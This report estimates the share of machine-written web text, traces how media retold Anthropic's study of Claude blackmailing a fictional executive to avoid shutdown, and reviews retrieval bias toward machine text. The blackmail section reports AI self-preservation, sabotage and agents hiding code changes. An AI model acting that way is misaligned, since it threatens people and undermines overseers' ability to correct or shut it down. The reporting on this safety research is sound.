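Visokay and colleagues made the most careful estimate so far. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, dated from January 2019 to August 2026, and kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words. About 58% of the archive's pages are that long. The sample excludes most social media and anything behind a login.

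The researchers used the 30 snapshots from before 2022 as a control, treating nearly every page flagged as machine-written as a mistake. To check this, they ran a commercial version of Pangram on 20,100 of the control pages, and it flagged two. They then built a statistical model to estimate the detectors' error rates and the machine-written share together.

The model estimates that 23.6% of pages had machine-written or machine-edited text in August 2026. An average snapshot holds about 1.6 billion pages long enough to count, so that is several hundred million pages. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

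The paper's 95% range of 22.9% to 24.4% understates the real uncertainty. Nobody has a large sample of web pages from 2022 onward that are certain to be human-written. If a detector flags more pages in 2026 than in 2024, machine-written text may have spread, or the detector may be making more false alarms, for instance because people have picked up the models' phrasing. Visokay and colleagues assumed that the error rates shifted once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. Fifteen versions of the model that shared this assumption gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. In a small trial, they instead let the false-alarm rate drift continuously. That model fitted the data about as well and gave a range of 9% to 22%.

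The estimate also depends heavily on one detector, Open Pangram. The researchers ran Binoculars on the English pages as a check, but in recent snapshots it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged. He and Govindan also used Binoculars, which is a reason for some caution about their finding that a fifth of the newest sites are mostly machine-written, although they judged whole sites rather than single pages.

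### Mostly on sites that few others link to

Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six tiers by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites that link to a site. It can be read as the share of time that someone following links at random would spend on that site.

The top tier contains about 900 sites, including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and Harvard. Machine-written or machine-edited text appears on 11.6% of its pages, compared with 27.5% in the lowest tier. Some top-tier sites host other people's pages, so a machine-written blog on a large platform may count as well connected. The two lowest tiers hold 99% of sites and about 70% of pages, and account for 79% of the growth since December 2021. They include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor, which fits the earlier finding that many machine-written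 sites belong to small service businesses.

Other differences are just as large:

| Kind of page | Share with machine-written or machine-edited text, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| Addresses ending in .com | 29.5% |
| Addresses ending in .org | 14.6% |
| Addresses ending in .edu | 6.1% |
| Addresses ending in .gov | 5.8% |
| At least 300 words | 30.2% |
| Under 150 words | 15.2% |

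The estimate for pages without English is the least reliable. In tests, Open Pangram detected only 36% of machine-written texts in other languages, and the estimate ranges from 13.3% to 18.4% under reasonable changes to the model.

A page that hardly anyone links to can still reach people. Someone following links at random would spend about 30% of their time in the top tier, so weighting each tier by the time spent there lowers the overall share to between 16% and 21%. But few people find pages that way. Search engines also cover obscure sites, which may hold the only close match for a narrow question. Bing searches by He and Govindan turned up many machine-written sites.

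Programs that collect training text for AI models also reach the edge of the web. A model trained on an unfiltered snapshot would get about 70% of its pages from the two lowest tiers. Developers filter the text, however, and how the remaining text affects a model is a separate question.

A cautious guess from the table is that the machine-written share of explanatory articles about AI could well exceed the overall 24%, because these articles tend to be long and the English-language ones are often on .com addresses. A reader who starts from university and government sites should find far less machine-written text. Nobody has checked either guess on pages about AI risk.

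### New pages, sites and articles

The machine-written share is higher among new pages, because much of what is online predates ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) drew 33 monthly samples from the Internet Archive, covering August 2022 to May 2025. They aimed for 10,000 web addresses a month, took no more than one page from any site, and kept English pages whose longest paragraph had at least 100 words. They then ran that paragraph through the detector Pangram. The share of sites it classified as machine-written or machine-assisted was about 35% by mid-2025.

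"New" here means new to the archive. Some of the pages may have been online for years before the archive found them, which would lower the figure.

Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center took 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. In July 2026 Open Pangram detected significant signs of machine writing or editing on 10% of them. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's launch, the share was 35%. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, and these are probably more often news stories and blog posts than shop pages or company home pages.

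The highest figure comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the search-marketing company Graphite. The company sampled 55,400 English articles with publication dates between January 2020 and March 2026 and ran three detectors on each. The share of new articles that were mostly machine-written was 35.9% one year after ChatGPT's launch and 48% after two years. It then barely changed, from 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 to 49.9% a year later.

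| Source | What it counted | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Existing pages in all languages with enough text | August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Existing English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's launch | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English sites, one page each | Mid-2025 | 35% |
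| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | 50% |

The gap between the first two rows is the hardest to explain. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 33% of English-only pages are machine-written, more than three times Pew's 10%, although both teams used the same free detector on the same archive. Part of the gap arises because Pew kept pages with very little text. If those pages contain no machine writing, 33% of the longer pages is about 19% of all pages. Pew also reported the flagged share without correcting for machine-written pages that the detector missed. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English pages, which is closer to Pew's figure but still above it.

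The rest of the difference probably comes from how strictly each team set the detector. Pew's version flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, while the version used by Visokay and colleagues flagged 4.5%. A detector that raises fewer false alarms usually also misses more machine-written text, so the 10% figure is probably too low for pages with a substantial amount of prose.

Graphite's flat line is compatible with the rapid growth among existing pages. Suppose 200 of 1,000 existing pages are machine-written, and publishers add 100 new pages, half of them machine-written. The share among new pages stays at 50%, while the overall share rises from 20% to nearly 23%.

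This doesn't explain why overall growth sped up after January 2025. Machine-written sites may have published faster, or owners may have rewritten old pages. The speed-up may also have come from pages that Graphite leaves out, such as the home pages of small businesses. That would fit with growth being concentrated at the edge of the web.

Graphite attributes the flat line to publishers finding that machine-written articles did badly in search. Another possibility is that newer models escape detection. Graphite tested this on 2,000 articles from each of three recent models, and no detector missed more than 4.9% of any model's articles. However, it generated all the articles by the same simple procedure and did not test drafts that a person had reworked.

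These figures mix text that a model wrote with text that it only edited. Edited text seems to be the smaller share among articles. In Graphite's sample, Pangram found machine-assisted passages in only 1.9% of articles, and another detector, GPTZero, classed 6.4% as mixed. But detectors give very different results on such text. Open Pangram flagged 94% of essays and scientific texts that people had written with a model, while Binoculars flagged 34%.

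All of these studies used some version of Pangram, so they could share the same errors. The best check on this is Graphite's comparison, in which two other companies' detectors showed the same trend.

### Newspapers

Newspapers, which have editors and a reputation to lose, use less machine-written text than the web's new articles as a whole. Russell and colleagues used Pangram to check 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025, and it flagged 9.1% as fully or partly machine-written. If Pangram's error rates were the same as in Graphite's tests, the corrected share would be about 7.5%. Small local papers published most of the flagged articles.

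Russell and colleagues read 200 of the flagged articles and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI, so readers would seldom have known about it. Only 12 of the newspapers had a public policy on AI use.

### Wording, tone and variety

Some differences between machine and human writing show up in simple counts. Bestvater and colleagues compared pages from 2023 and 2026, using only those published after ChatGPT's launch. Long dashes and a group of words that models favour, such as "delve" and "testament", became about twice as frequent. Sentences like "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled in frequency, but still appear only about once in 4,000 words.

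The favoured words had already doubled in frequency by early 2024 and then levelled off, while long dashes barely increased until 2025. This may be because newer models write differently, in which case a reader who has learned to spot "delve" is looking for a sign of older models.

People are poor at spotting machine writing. In an experiment in *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025), respondents had to say which of four options a model had written. They most often chose the one written by a human.

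Dolezal and colleagues tested six common beliefs about what machine-written text is doing to the web. They first surveyed 853 US adults, asking about 300 of them whether they agreed with each belief. Then they looked for a matching change in their monthly samples. The last column below gives the correlation between each measure and the machine-written share, on a scale from −1 to 1. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least that strong if the two were unrelated.

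| Belief | People who agreed | Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The range of ideas and viewpoints shrinks | 60.9% | Similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47 (p = 0.004) |
| False information becomes more frequent | 75.1% | Share of claims that fact-checkers refuted | −0.19 (p = 0.27) |
| Writing becomes sanitised and cheerful | 72.0% | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 (p = 0.0003) |
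| Articles link less to outside sources | 69.9% | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 (p = 0.48) |
| Text gets longer and says less | 60.7% | How far software can compress the text | −0.02 (p = 0.89) |
| Individual styles disappear | 83.0% | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 (p = 0.17) |

The percentages for the question about false information add up to 110% once neutral and disagreeing answers are included, so at least one of them is wrong. Among those who took a side, 91% of people with an unfavourable view of AI agreed with the statements, compared with 71% of the rest.

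Only the findings on meaning and tone are statistically significant, and both remain so after correcting for the six tests. However, the machine-written share rose through most of the period, so anything else that changed steadily between 2022 and 2025 would also correlate with it. The direct comparison between machine-written and human pages is more convincing, and it agrees with these findings.

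Dolezal and colleagues measured how similar pages were in meaning, using software that turns each text into a list of 384 numbers and gives texts on related subjects similar lists. The average similarity between two pages was 0.070 for machine-written pages and 0.053 for the others. That is about a third higher, but identical texts would score 1, so two random machine-written pages still have almost nothing in common.

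The measure also doesn't distinguish similar subjects from similar viewpoints. If models write many pages about plumbing and few about poetry, machine-written pages will resemble one another even if their opinions about plumbing vary widely. Testing whether machine-written text narrows the debate about AI risk would require comparing pages on that subject alone. The result isn't obvious, because a model that rewrites news stories can also add variety, as the title of *AI-driven imitation* suggests, while leaving out the sources of the information.

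The difference in tone is much larger. Machine-written pages averaged 0.70 on the positivity score, against 0.34 for the others. Commercial pages may explain some of this, since business websites tend to be positive whoever writes them. If machine-written articles about AI's dangers have the same tone, they could sound milder than their sources, but Dolezal and colleagues didn't look at individual topics.

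The lack of a significant change in style is hard to reconcile with the Pew word counts. However, overlap in three-character sequences is a crude measure and could easily miss a rise in the use of certain phrases.

### Could the fact-check have found more errors?

The result on false information bears most directly on public knowledge. Three-quarters of the people surveyed said they were seeing more of it, but Dolezal and colleagues found no sign of an increase. However, their fact-check was small. A language model picked out up to five factual claims from each page, and fifty people recruited online each checked five pages, with some overlap so that the researchers could compare verdicts. That makes roughly 200 different pages over 33 months, or about six pages and at most 30 claims a month.

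Suppose that 5% of claims on human-written pages are false, compared with 10% on machine-written pages. As the machine-written share rises from zero to 35%, the overall rate of false claims rises from 5% to 6.75%. In a monthly sample of 30 claims, the expected number of false claims would rise from 1.5 to about 2, while chance alone typically moves the count up or down by more than one. Under these assumptions, a study of this size would find a significant correlation only about one time in ten. Even if machine-written claims were false four times as often as human ones, the study would usually miss the difference.

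The scoring also made errors harder to find. The checkers could mark a claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking evidence, and only "refuted" counted as an error. That works for a wrong date but not for most invented details, because someone who searches for a nonexistent NASA engineer will usually find nothing, and "not enough evidence" is then the correct answer. The checkers also worked quickly, taking 41 minutes on average, which leaves about 100 seconds per claim if every page supplied five claims.

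If machine-written pages were mostly false and their spread had raised the rate of refuted claims by tens of percentage points, even this test would probably have detected the rise. But it can't distinguish a web that is as accurate as before from one that has become moderately less accurate. A stronger test would compare claims from machine-written and human pages directly, as Russell and colleagues did when they found more fabrications in flagged newspaper articles.

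The method would work especially poorly on pages about AI risk. Dolezal and colleagues told the language model to skip predictions, opinions and vague statements, which makes sense for finding claims that people can check. But much of the content on these pages is prediction, such as when a system might escape human control or how many jobs it will eliminate. An article could exaggerate every one of these predictions and the method would still find no refuted claims.

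## What happens to claims about AI risk on ad-funded sites?

In May 2026 Anthropic published an explanation of why its model Claude had used blackmail in tests. News organisations, small blogs and two sites owned by Brown Brothers Media retold it, and several presented Anthropic's belief about the cause as established fact. Anthropic's documents are free to read, so anyone can compare them with the retellings. The retellings are direct evidence about text on AI risk, but they cover only one story.

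### The blackmail test

In the 2025 tests, Anthropic's researchers gave a model access to the email of an invented company, where it could read that an executive called Kyle Johnson was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

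The researchers had designed the scenario to encourage blackmail. In a more extreme version, the model's actions could lead to the executive's death. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic called this version "extremely contrived" and even less likely than the blackmail scenario.

Readers who see only the 96% figure are also seeing just the worst result from one scenario. In *Teaching Claude why*, a post for general readers, Anthropic wrote that earlier models would sometimes blackmail "up to 96% of the time". It reported an average of 22% for Claude Sonnet 4 across three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

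### Three versions of the explanation

Anthropic explained the behaviour in a technical post, the post for general readers and a thread on X, and the shortest of these made the strongest claims.

In the technical post *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible causes of Claude 4's behaviour in a blackmail test. Training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded bad behaviour, training for other skills might have done so, or the safety training might have left a gap in which the model fell back on what it had learned from web text in pre-training. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations with a user, whereas in the test the model acted alone with an email account.

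Two results support this account. When the team gave a smaller model a cut-down version of the safety training, its misbehaviour fell only slightly and soon levelled off, which suggests that the training was too weak but not that it did harm. In a simulation, Claude Sonnet 4 also sabotaged cancer research more often when the researchers gave the AI in the scenario a different name, as if the safety training applied mainly to a character called Claude.

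Kutasov and colleagues then suggested, more speculatively, that the model may have treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and carried on as such stories usually do. They wrote that it "most likely learned" what to expect of AIs from science fiction. The post for general readers describes the gap in training but doesn't mention science fiction as the source.

On X, the order was reversed. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the thread, in which Anthropic wrote that it believed the behaviour came originally from online writing that depicts AIs as evil and keen to preserve themselves. Anthropic added only in the next sentence that its later training had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. So the simplification began with Anthropic, which gave hurried journalists a sentence they could quote.

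### Did science fiction cause the blackmail?

The most direct test would be to train one model on text that includes stories about evil AI and another on the same text without them. Other researchers have run controlled experiments of roughly this kind on text about AI. Kutasov and colleagues instead added 14 million tokens of new stories about AIs that behave well, and found that the model misbehaved less. With a larger mixture of such stories and documents about Claude's constitution, the written principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

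That shows the stories helped, but good examples could improve a model regardless of where it learned the bad habit. It could have learned about blackmail from crime reports and spy novels that have no AI in them. The researchers were also unsure why the stories worked. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations, and the team thought any stories about kind, ethical AIs might be enough.

Anthropic later reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored perfectly on the blackmail test. But Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that resembled the test, so their scores are weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios. Anthropic also conceded that its checks could not rule out situations in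 which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action.

### How the wording changed

The retellings came from very different kinds of outlet. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, a business magazine, published *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*. Leistner wrote *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* for the broadcaster Euronews. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) drew on the technical post as well as the thread. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts* reproduces a report from TechCrunch, a technology news site.

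Less prominent sites also covered it, including Delimiter and AI Productivity (*Claude's Blackmail Behavior Traced to Sci-Fi Evil-AI Tropes in Training Data*). Brown Brothers Media owned both Space Daily, which published *Claude tried to blackmail its testers in 96% of trials* (2026), and Silicon Canals, whose editors later rewrote their article and described what had been wrong with the original. None of these pages shows whether a person or a model wrote it.

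| Outlet | How it described the cause | What it kept of the doubt or the test |
|---|---|---|
| MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East | The responses "may have originated" in training data | Quotes "We believe" |
| Ars Technica | Headline: Anthropic "blames" science fiction | Anthropic "thinks"; quotes "most likely" |
| Leistner | Headline: stories "were responsible" | Quotes "We believe"; mentions tests before release |
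| Slashdot, quoting TechCrunch | Headline: portrayals "were responsible" | Quotes "We believe"; mentions a fictional company |
| The Next Web | Headline: Claude "learned to blackmail by reading stories" | Calls the explanation "plausible"; notes that 96% is not a real-world rate |
| Space Daily | Headline: "the reason isn't rogue intelligence" | "Most plausible explanation"; describes a simulated email system |
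| Delimiter | Claude misbehaved "after processing fictional narratives" | Credits the account to Anthropic's researchers |
| AI Productivity | Anthropic "confirmed" that fiction was "directly responsible" | "In earlier testing" |
| Silicon Canals, before the correction | Science fiction as "a proven cause" | Overgeneralised the 96%, by its own later account |

"Anthropic says stories were responsible" attributes the claim to Anthropic but omits the company's uncertainty. The established outlets mostly restored it a few lines down, so the distortion is fairly mild, though people who saw only the headline would have missed the correction. "Confirmed" is worse because it implies that Anthropic checked the explanation and found it to be true. AI Productivity also misnamed the company "Anthropologic".

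Another change affects whom readers would hold responsible. Neither The Next Web nor Leistner mentions the gap in safety training that Anthropic's researchers considered largely to blame for the blackmail. Their readers learn that novelists and internet users taught Claude to blackmail, and may not realise that Anthropic had trained it too narrowly. In *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*, written for *Futurism*, Vermes makes the opposite mistake. According to the line under the headline, Anthropic would rather blame the internet than its "poor training", but Anthropic's two longer posts are largely about what that training lacked.

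Smaller details changed as well. The target of the blackmail was a fictional executive, but Delimiter called him "a user" and Space Daily's headline referred to "its testers". IFLScience, a popular science site, reported that Claude was a bit more likely to attempt blackmail under another name, but the rates Kutasov and colleagues published for different names came from the test about sabotaging cancer research. The Jerusalem Post credited Anthropic with the term "self-behavioral drift", which doesn't appear in Anthropic's post for general readers.

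The Next Web's account of the remedy is misleading in a less obvious way, because it omits the most useful finding in the research. It describes training examples in which AI characters face the same sort of dilemma and choose better. Anthropic did try this, but preferred a set in which a human user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. This second set was much smaller and worked just as well, and the improvement was more likely to carry over to new situations because the examples were so unlike the test.

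### The Silicon Canals correction

The corrected article in Silicon Canals is unusually informative because it includes a note, dated 3 October 2026, on what the earlier version got wrong. According to the note, that version had treated science fiction as a proven cause and had "overgeneralised the 96% rate and later zero-blackmail results". Silicon Canals now explains the gap in safety training and adds, citing an Anthropic footnote, that later models' pre-training data may have included descriptions of the blackmail test, which would make their perfect scores less impressive.

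According to Silicon Canals' *About* page, Brown Brothers Media acquired the site in November 2025, and the site's main source of income is display advertising. The article discusses work that Anthropic published on 8 May 2026, so it must have appeared under that ownership.

The faulty version could have been online for up to 148 days. The correction came 16 days after *Futurism* published its investigation of the company. Nothing shows that the investigation prompted the correction, but the timing makes it poor evidence of how readily the company fixed mistakes without public scrutiny.

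The editorial policy that Silicon Canals published on 19 October allows AI to "produce much of an initial draft" and requires a member of the team to review and approve every article. The policy is later than the article and doesn't show how the article was written. It's also unclear how much checking the staff could do. In *Welcoming Space Daily and Scandinavia Standard to the Network*, Brown gave the company's size as 12 publications and 25 people. If the network published only 3,000 articles a month and all 25 people did nothing but review them, each would have had six to check every working day, or about 80 minutes per article. At 9,000 articles a month, that falls to 27 minutes. Kutasov and colleagues' technical post runs to several thousand words, so reading it carefully could take that long.

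The corrected Silicon Canals article is more accurate about the cause than most of the established outlets' versions, but people who read the uncorrected article are unlikely to return and see the correction.

If Space Daily corrected its story, copies on other sites wouldn't change either. On 2 August 2026, almost three months after the story was published, somebody reposted much of it on the forum Free Republic. The forum carries no advertising and says donations are its only source of funds, so a claim that ad money helped to produce can keep spreading on sites without ads.

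### From a third of new websites to a third of the web

Another claim, about AI's effect on the web, changed in a similar way. Dolezal and colleagues found that about 35% of newly archived sites were machine-written or machine-assisted. 404 Media's headline, *Study Finds A Third of New Websites are AI-Generated*, leaves out "assisted". The detector classed only 17.6% of new sites as fully machine-written, so machine-assisted sites made up about half of the total.

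*35 Percent of the Web is AI generated Now, Stanford-Imperial Study Finds* (Mahasenan, 2026) then dropped "new" from its headline, though its first sentence correctly refers to newly published websites. Projected back to May 2025, the estimates by Visokay and colleagues imply that about 13.5% of existing pages contained machine-written or machine-edited text, well under half of the 35% in the headline. The two studies used different samples, so this is only a rough comparison.

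The study's small fact-check did not detect a difference in accuracy between human and machine-assisted pages. Mahasenan also reported this result, but described accuracy as statistically similar, as if the check had shown that there was no difference.

A report on the same study, *AI Now Dominates Over a Third of New Web Content*, appeared with identical text on two sites whose addresses refer to sports betting. It states that 17.6% of new websites had "no human editing", which no AI-text detector can establish. It also claims, in one sentence, that automated traffic exceeds human traffic and that bots account for nearly half of web activity, which can't both be true of the same traffic. The rewording in *AI-Generated Content on the Rise*, a version on one of the two sites, removed this confusion by attributing different figures to two companies, Cloudflare and Imperva.

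A third wording, *AI Now Powers Over a Third of New Websites, Landmark Study Reveals*, appeared on three more sites, one with a casino-themed address. Whatschat used a fourth, *AI's Growing Footprint*. In all, six sites carried the same news in at least four wordings. Their addresses all have the same ending, but this doesn't prove that they have the same owner.

These pages look like the output of an automated system. On one of the three sites, the byline of *AI Now Powers Over a Third of New Websites, Landmark Study Reveals* has a blank where the author's name should be. One of the betting-themed sites follows *AI Now Dominates Over a Third of New Web Content* with links to articles on quantum physics, phone discounts and kimchi. But this evidence doesn't settle whether a model wrote the articles, because software can republish text that a person wrote, and a careless person can leave a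 byline empty.

### When AI tools supply the error

AI tools can also put false material into a report from the start, whereas in the cases so far somebody distorted a real document. The blog post *A right-wing media chain tried to replace 47 newspapers with AI* was about a chain that had supposedly bought local papers, replaced their journalists with AI and then collapsed. The blogger later added an apology because the story didn't seem to be true. It came from The Editorial, which appeared to be an entirely AI-generated newsroom. Some of the newspapers still appeared to exist, and the blogger doubted that The Editorial's journalists were real people.

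That story was about AI causing the loss of local journalism, and it appealed to the blogger, who already worried about this. The blogger retracted it only because a reader pointed out the problem. The blogger wrote only that The Editorial "appears" to be AI-generated, and nobody has established who runs it.

Large newsrooms have made related mistakes on other subjects. *Columbia Journalism Review* reports that the *New York Times* issued a correction after printing an AI tool's summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him. The same could happen in reporting on AI, since a reporter may well ask a chatbot to summarise a long technical post. If the chatbot changed "most likely learned" to "learned" and the reporter put the summary in quotation marks, readers would have no reason to suspect that the researcher never wrote it.

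### What bulk publishing adds

Established outlets also made several of these errors, so bulk publishers didn't introduce the problem. Bulk publishers weren't especially fast, either. The Next Web and Space Daily both published on 11 May, three days after Anthropic. The lack of reporting wasn't unique to bulk publishers, since The Next Web, Leistner and Vermes quote no researcher outside Anthropic on whether the explanation holds up.

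Ad-funded sites can add more copies of a claim. Creative Collaboration's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) has the same text as The Next Web's article and appeared on the same day. An exact copy adds no new mistakes, and it keeps the original's warning that 96% is not a real-world rate. It also earns little from search, because Google groups duplicates. Rewording the article can avoid this grouping, but each rewording can also drop a "most likely" or misidentify an executive as a user. A publisher who wants visits from search therefore has a reason to reword articles rather than copy them, despite the greater risk of error.

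Errors can also build up when sites copy from one another. Suppose four in five retellings preserve the original degree of doubt, and each writer works only from the previous version. After three retellings, about half of the versions still express that degree of doubt (0.8³ = 0.51), and after six, about a quarter do. Writers can avoid this by going back to the original, but that takes time, which sites producing cheap pages have little incentive to spend.

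Two traced claims show that these changes happen and that a false version can stay online for months, but not how common this is. They also can't show whether machine-written pages distort claims more than human-written ones do, because nobody has established how most of these pages were produced. The choice of examples is also biased, because Silicon Canals stands out for admitting a mistake, and a site that never corrects anything leaves no such record. A fair estimate would need many claims about AI risk and a random sample of the pages that repeat each one. Researchers would then check every page against the original and compare ad-funded sites with others.

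### Alarm and reassurance

Frightening stories are an obvious way to attract readers. Daily AI Bites' *Anthropic's Claude Tried to BLACKMAIL an Executive* calls Anthropic's solution "even more terrifying than the problem", based on the false claim that the company taught Claude that good behaviour is strategically advantageous. Anthropic's training examples were about ethical reasons. In a sample that Kutasov and colleagues published, the retrained model rejects blackmail as a betrayal of "basic ethical principles" and accepts being shut down.

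Some of the alarm came from the research itself. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the blackmail exercise was meant to give policymakers something "visceral" that would make the risk seem real to people who had never considered it. The researchers wanted a scenario that people would remember and repeat, though that doesn't make the results false.

Reassurance can attract readers too. Space Daily opens its headline with the 96% figure and then says the cause isn't rogue intelligence, which appeals both to anxious readers and to those who think the anxiety is silly. Anthropic had compared explanations of how training produced the behaviour. It had not ruled out what most people would call rogue intelligence, since a model that learned from stories to resist shutdown could still resist it.

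A site earns the same from ads whether a visitor is frightened or relieved, and none of these sites has published figures showing whether the frightening or the reassuring version drew more visits. Evidence from other topics is mixed. AutoBait called for fear and anger, while Dolezal and colleagues found a cheerful tone on machine-written pages.

Either version can mislead readers. Someone who takes the 96% as a general rate will greatly overestimate how often Claude threatens people. Someone who reads that the problem was science fiction, and that Anthropic has fixed it, may think models no longer do such things. But in a later study of simulated workplaces, Anthropic reported AI agents that altered records, hid a change to code and mislabelled a transcript.

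## Do machine-written pages make search and AI answers worse?

A reader who doubts a story about Claude's blackmail can search for it or ask a chatbot, and either way software decides which pages come up. Machine-written pages might outrank better ones, or fill the results with versions of the same few sources. Researchers have tested both possibilities for machine-written text in general. None of the studies below covered AI risk specifically, so applying their findings to it is an inference.

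### Why ranking systems might favour machine-written text

Search software can score a page by its words or by its meaning. In word matching, a page scores higher if it contains the query's words, and rare words count for more than common ones. BM25 is a standard formula for this. In meaning-based retrieval, a neural network turns the query and each page into lists of numbers, and the software ranks pages by how closely their numbers match the query's. This lets it connect "can AI escape" with a page that only mentions "loss of control".

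If a publisher supplies a search query, a language model can write a page that has the query's words in the heading and answers the question in the first few lines. The publisher can also afford separate pages for "can AI escape" and "has an AI ever escaped". A newspaper would probably cover both questions in one article, which may match each query less closely.

Search systems may favor machine-written text even when nobody tailors it to a query. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Retrievers Are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, reported that meaning-based systems tended to rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. They suggested that machine-written text is easier to match because its meaning is more focused and less noisy. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) offered a related explanation, that these systems overrate text whose wording a language model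 can easily predict.

More recent experiments trace the preference for machine-written text to how developers train search systems. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, mixed 5,183 scientific texts with versions that the model Llama 2 had reworded, then ran 300 queries. A search system called Contriever at first favoured human-written text, putting a correct human-written text at the top for 27.7% of queries and a correct machine-written one for 22.7%. After further training on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and passages that people had marked as relevant, it put a correct machine-written text at the top for 31.0% of queries and a correct human-written one for 24.0%.

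Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, found the same pattern more widely. They tested 13 systems on 14 collections, each with human-written passages and machine-written counterparts. The five systems whose training relied on relevance judgements favoured machine-written text in all 70 pairings, though in nine of them the preference was small enough to be chance. The other eight systems gave mixed results. A neutral system would give machine-written passages half of the top five places, counting higher places for more, but the five systems gave them between 50.5% and 67%.

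Huang, Bi and colleagues think the systems learn a shortcut from the human judgements. The passages that people mark as relevant tend to be more fluent than the rest and to use slightly more specific words, and machine-written text has both traits. But predictable wording is barely correlated with the scores (−0.033 at most), and Xion and Nejdl found that it was hardly better than chance at picking out the relevant text. The exact cause is therefore unsettled. Developers can still reduce the bias, as Huang, Bi and colleagues did by choosing training examples that were more alike in style.

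Search formulas that match words rank documents higher when they share the query's vocabulary, and have no built-in preference for human or machine writing. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that these formulas tended to rank human-written documents higher for queries written by people, and machine-written documents higher when GPT-4 had reworded the same queries.

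This could matter a good deal for AI answer engines, because they often write their own search queries. When someone asks a chatbot about AI risk, it may reword the question before searching, and a model's wording would favor pages that a model wrote.

The chatbot also selects which retrieved pages to cite. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* reports that models given authorship information can favour sources explicitly attributed to humans. Web pages rarely carry reliable authorship labels, so this preference would seldom help chatbots avoid citing machine-written pages.

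These experiments compare texts with the same meaning and leave out most of what a commercial search engine uses to rank pages. A small advantage in matching might make no difference against a university page with thousands of links from other sites. It is more likely to determine the ranking when all the competing pages are obscure.

### Product searches around the launch of ChatGPT

Search engines had trouble with cheaply produced commercial text even before language models lowered the cost of producing it. For *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues ran 7,392 searches such as "best headphones" on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which shows Google's results. They saved the top 20 results in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's launch, and repeated the searches about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023.

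Affiliate links appeared on 29% of the pages from Startpage, 42% from Bing and 41% from DuckDuckGo, but on only 2.35% of pages in a large web collection. Much of that gap is expected because people who search for the best headphones want reviews, which often carry such links. A fairer comparison is with a simple research search engine that used BM25 on the same collection, where 18% of the results had affiliate links. On the commercial engines, pages nearer the top had more affiliate links on average, and their text was longer and more repetitive.

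Google's changes to its ranking system helped for a while. Several spam sites disappeared after the updates of August and September 2022, but pages full of affiliate links returned between updates. By the end of the year, Google's results had somewhat less affiliate spam than at the start. Bing improved more, but from a worse position. Over the same period, the vocabulary of the pages became less varied on all the engines, which the researchers took as a sign of falling quality.

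Bevendorff and colleagues did not test whether people or models had written the pages, so their study can't show how language models affected search. It provides a baseline from a time when people still had to write much of the low-quality text online and search engines were holding it back only with difficulty. He and Govindan did measure authorship in their 2025 Bing searches, but they used how-to questions and didn't assess the pages' quality, so the two studies don't establish a trend in quality.

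### Adding machine-written pages one at a time

A controlled experiment can separate the effect of machine-written pages from other changes on the web. Yu, Kim and Kim (*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, 2026) took 1,000 questions with known answers from MS MARCO and collected ten web pages for each through Google. They had a small language model, GPT-5-nano, write 20 more pages per question. The model wrote each page by combining a random selection of the ten originals, and was told to work like a search optimisation specialist and include distinctive words from those pages.

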